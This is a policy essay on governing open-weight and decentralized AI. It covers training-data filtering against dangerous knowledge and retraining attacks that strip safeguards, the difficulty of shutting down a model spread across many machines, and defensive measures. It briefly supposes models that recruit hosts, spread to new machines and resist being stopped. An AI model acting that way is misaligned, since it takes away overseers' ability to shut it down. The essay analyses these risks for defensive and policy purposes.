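Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. This works badly for open weights, because the knowledge is still in the model and a little retraining can make it accessible again. Researchers at UK AISI and EleutherAI, the former volunteer collective, tried to keep the knowledge out from the beginning.

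In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of terms to find text about biology that could help with weapons. In one version, they removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the training text. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

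The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but knew much less about the dangerous ones. They stayed that way through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This was still a cheap attack. By the usual rule of thumb it took

$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^8 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

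or about half a day on one H100 at 30 percent of its peak speed. The experiment cannot show how the filter would hold up against someone with a hundred times as much computing power.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information they received while answering a question, for example from a search tool. None of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that supplied such information and also retrained the model.

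Filtering training data has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. OpenAI did report that versions it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such safeguards remain hard to evaluate. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science and may work much worse for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. K3.1 Pro, for example, was still good at hacking after Moonshot filtered its training data.

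Filtering could help with decentralized training too. O'Brien and colleagues started from DCLM, the public dataset that supplied most of Covenant-72B's training text, and they published the data they used. A collective that wanted a safer model could reuse their method at little cost, but any collective or company could also ignore it.

### The no-off problem

Long considers the no-off problem the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. A company can switch off its servers if its model behaves dangerously, but a network keeps the model running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. If the model earns money for the owners of those machines, they will be reluctant to disconnect, and others will want to join. A persuasive model might recruit new participants itself.

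Redundancy makes a network much harder to stop. Suppose a network splits a model into seven stages and keeps each on 15 machines, roughly as Pluralis-8B did during training. The model stops only when all 15 copies of at least one stage are offline. If each machine's owner independently obeys a shutdown order with probability $q$, the chance that the order works is

$$1 - (1 - q^{15})^7$$

This is 80 percent if nine in ten owners obey on average, but only 22 percent if eight in ten do. Even a successful shutdown might not last, because someone with a saved copy of the missing stage could bring the model back.

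Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could ruin a model still in training by joining the run in large numbers and submitting bad updates. This works only if the network is poor at detecting such updates, and every network that pays its contributors has a strong reason to improve its detection. Once detection is good enough, the remaining option might be to disrupt the communication lines between the machines.

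No large model has created this problem yet, because a company has coordinated each big decentralized training run. Published weights pose a similar problem, because anyone with a copy can restart a model that a government has shut down.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.ai, which publishes frontier weights, has an interest in that conclusion. Public weights may not make a model more likely to escape human control, but they would leave people with fewer ways to respond if it did. The lack of evidence is also not very reassuring, because nobody has yet had to recall a truly dangerous model.

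Long still concludes that his kind of network would reduce risk overall. His best argument is that if nobody can extract the weights, no single user can remove the safeguards, because changes need the group's approval. That would be an advantage over open weights, but it would depend on the group's good judgment, and a group that profits from a model may not want to restrict it.

Based on evidence from 2026, a world where the most capable AI is outside any state's control would probably be more dangerous in the short run, because attackers can already use open models and many organizations have weak defenses. The argument that such a world could prevent a concentration of power concerns the longer term and is harder to test. If a single government or company could otherwise gain permanent control, more crime and accidents might be worth accepting. Better defenses would help with both dangers,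 since people who feel safe have less reason to give up power in exchange for protection.

### What governments can do without a treaty

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability. Only rich companies can train the best model at any given time, so governments can watch them. But once a model can help a beginner attack a power grid, building another model that can do so keeps getting cheaper.

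A government that tried to contain such an ability forever would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls have been enormously costly and were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Chips are a much weaker point of control for AI than enriched uranium is for bombs.

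Toner would instead treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Governments could help operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, build up medical supplies and plan for recovery. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying dangerous open releases somewhat and getting better at predicting new abilities. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

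| Measure | Companies' open weights | Decentralized training | Research collectives | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing defenses during the lag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very short lags, and models that act on their own |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suppliers that do not screen, and every non-biological threat |
| Duties on hosts and chip renters | Large models | When contributors rent chips | When they rent chips | Small models, private machines and foreign hosts |
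| Liability for developers | If they have money within a court's reach | Mainly the coordinating company | Rarely | Harm too large for anyone to pay for |
| Staged release | Yes | Only if contributors cannot keep full copies | Difficult if they work in public | Leaks, and rivals that publish first |
| Shared testing | Yes | Yes, if testers can get access | Yes, if testers can get access | Testers who cannot block a release |

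**Screening DNA orders** works the same way whoever built the model. Companies that make DNA compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A country can require this of its own suppliers without a rival's agreement. Screening also covers obtaining materials, a step that Hong and colleagues left out of their trial because they supplied the materials themselves. But a customer can look for a supplier that does not screen, and a comparison with known threats may miss a new one.

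**Hosting companies** could restore some of the control that developers give up when they publish weights. A host can check its customers, keep safety filters running and close the accounts of people who plan attacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that misusing the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Most attackers would therefore need to rent chips or pay a host, giving the provider a chance to notice suspicious activity.

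Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* claims that models cheap enough to run locally have already made it impossible to detect weapons-related misuse. This is true of small models but not yet of the largest ones. Buterin expects anything possible on a supercomputer to be possible on a laptop about five years later, so the claim will become more accurate over time. Requiring hosting companies to watch for weapons projects would therefore mostly delay undetectable misuse by a few years. It would also let those companies see a lot of innocent customers' private work.

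**Liability** would give people a financial reason to be careful. Buterin would start with users, who decide what to do with a model, and add hosts and developers because many users could not pay for the damage. The same difficulty applies to small developers. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company with only $7.6 million, the amount Pluralis raised, can expect to lose no more than

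$$0.01 \times \$7.6 \text{ million} = \$76{,}000$$

Lawsuits would do little to deter such a company and even less to deter anonymous volunteers. Buterin's more original suggestion is to make the owners of computers liable if an AI takes them over and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage better security against every kind of model, including foreign ones. But it would also punish some victims, such as a small hospital that might go bankrupt before it could improve its security. Requiring insurance might work better, because insurers could insist on basic precautions before providing coverage.

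**Staged release** lets a developer watch how people use a model before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to discover unexpected uses and change the safeguards or reconsider whether to publish. It suits Moonshot and Z.ai, which already sell access first, better than a project like Covenant-72B, where every participant has a full copy during training.

**Shared testing** has improved, but testers still have little time and no power to block a release. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, only after Moonshot had released it. For K3, CAISI and UK AISI published their results four days before the weights came out, which was still far too late for Moonshot to retrain the model if the results had been alarming.

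Testers also need to examine what an open model can do after people modify it. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without its built-in safeguards, although it acknowledged that users can remove them. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should test their models under realistic tampering before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot add protections after release. It would also take society's defenses into account, so a model that is too dangerous to publish in January might be acceptable in June if hospitals have fixed their software by then.

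### Four months' warning

Suppose a new closed model can break into remote-access software that thousands of hospitals use, and an open model will be able to do the same in four months, the low end of UK AISI's estimate of the lag. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the lag at five to seven months.

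In the first month, the closed model's developer would confirm the result with government testers, restrict the ability to trusted users and warn the software's maker. Engineers would use the closed model to find the flaws and write fixes. Hospitals would then have three months to install the fixes, and would have to be quick because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, as in Epoch AI's test on Firefox.

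If half of the remaining hospitals install the fix every $h$ months, the share still exposed after $t$ months is

$$2^{-t/h}$$

With invented but plausible speeds, an extra month makes the following difference:

| Time for half the remaining hospitals to install the fix | Exposed after 3 months | Exposed after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| One month | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Three months | 50% | 40% |

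Delaying the open release by a month is useful if hospitals install fixes reasonably quickly. If they are slow, money for technicians would do more good than a delay. Governments would therefore need to know how long hospitals take, and could start measuring that now.

In the third month, testers would ask the leading open developers for early access to their next models and try them with the safeguards removed. If a model could carry out the attack, they would ask the developer to delay its release. A Chinese company might refuse an American request, but Chinese hospitals use vulnerable software too, so Beijing would have its own reason to insist on a delay. By the fourth month, hospitals that had not installed the fix should disconnect the software, and all hospitals should have backups and a plan for working without computers. Hosting companies could watch for attempts at the attack, but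 they would miss criminals who ran the model on their own chips.

Defenders could gain more time if closed developers reported dangerous abilities as soon as they found them, which may be weeks or months before release.

If the ability were biological, four months would be too short to develop a new vaccine but long enough to tighten DNA screening and distribute protective equipment. Governments have also had more than four months' warning. Toner wrote in 2025 that models able to help beginners create known pathogens were already foreseeable, so the time to prepare had begun.

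The plan would work least well against a model that spread to new machines on its own and resisted attempts to stop it. Secure computers would slow it down, but Toner is much less confident that societies can adapt to machines more capable than people. For that emergency, Buterin suggests building industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use every week. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. But the chips would have to be in place beforehand, which would require a kind of agreement between rivals that the other measures don't need.
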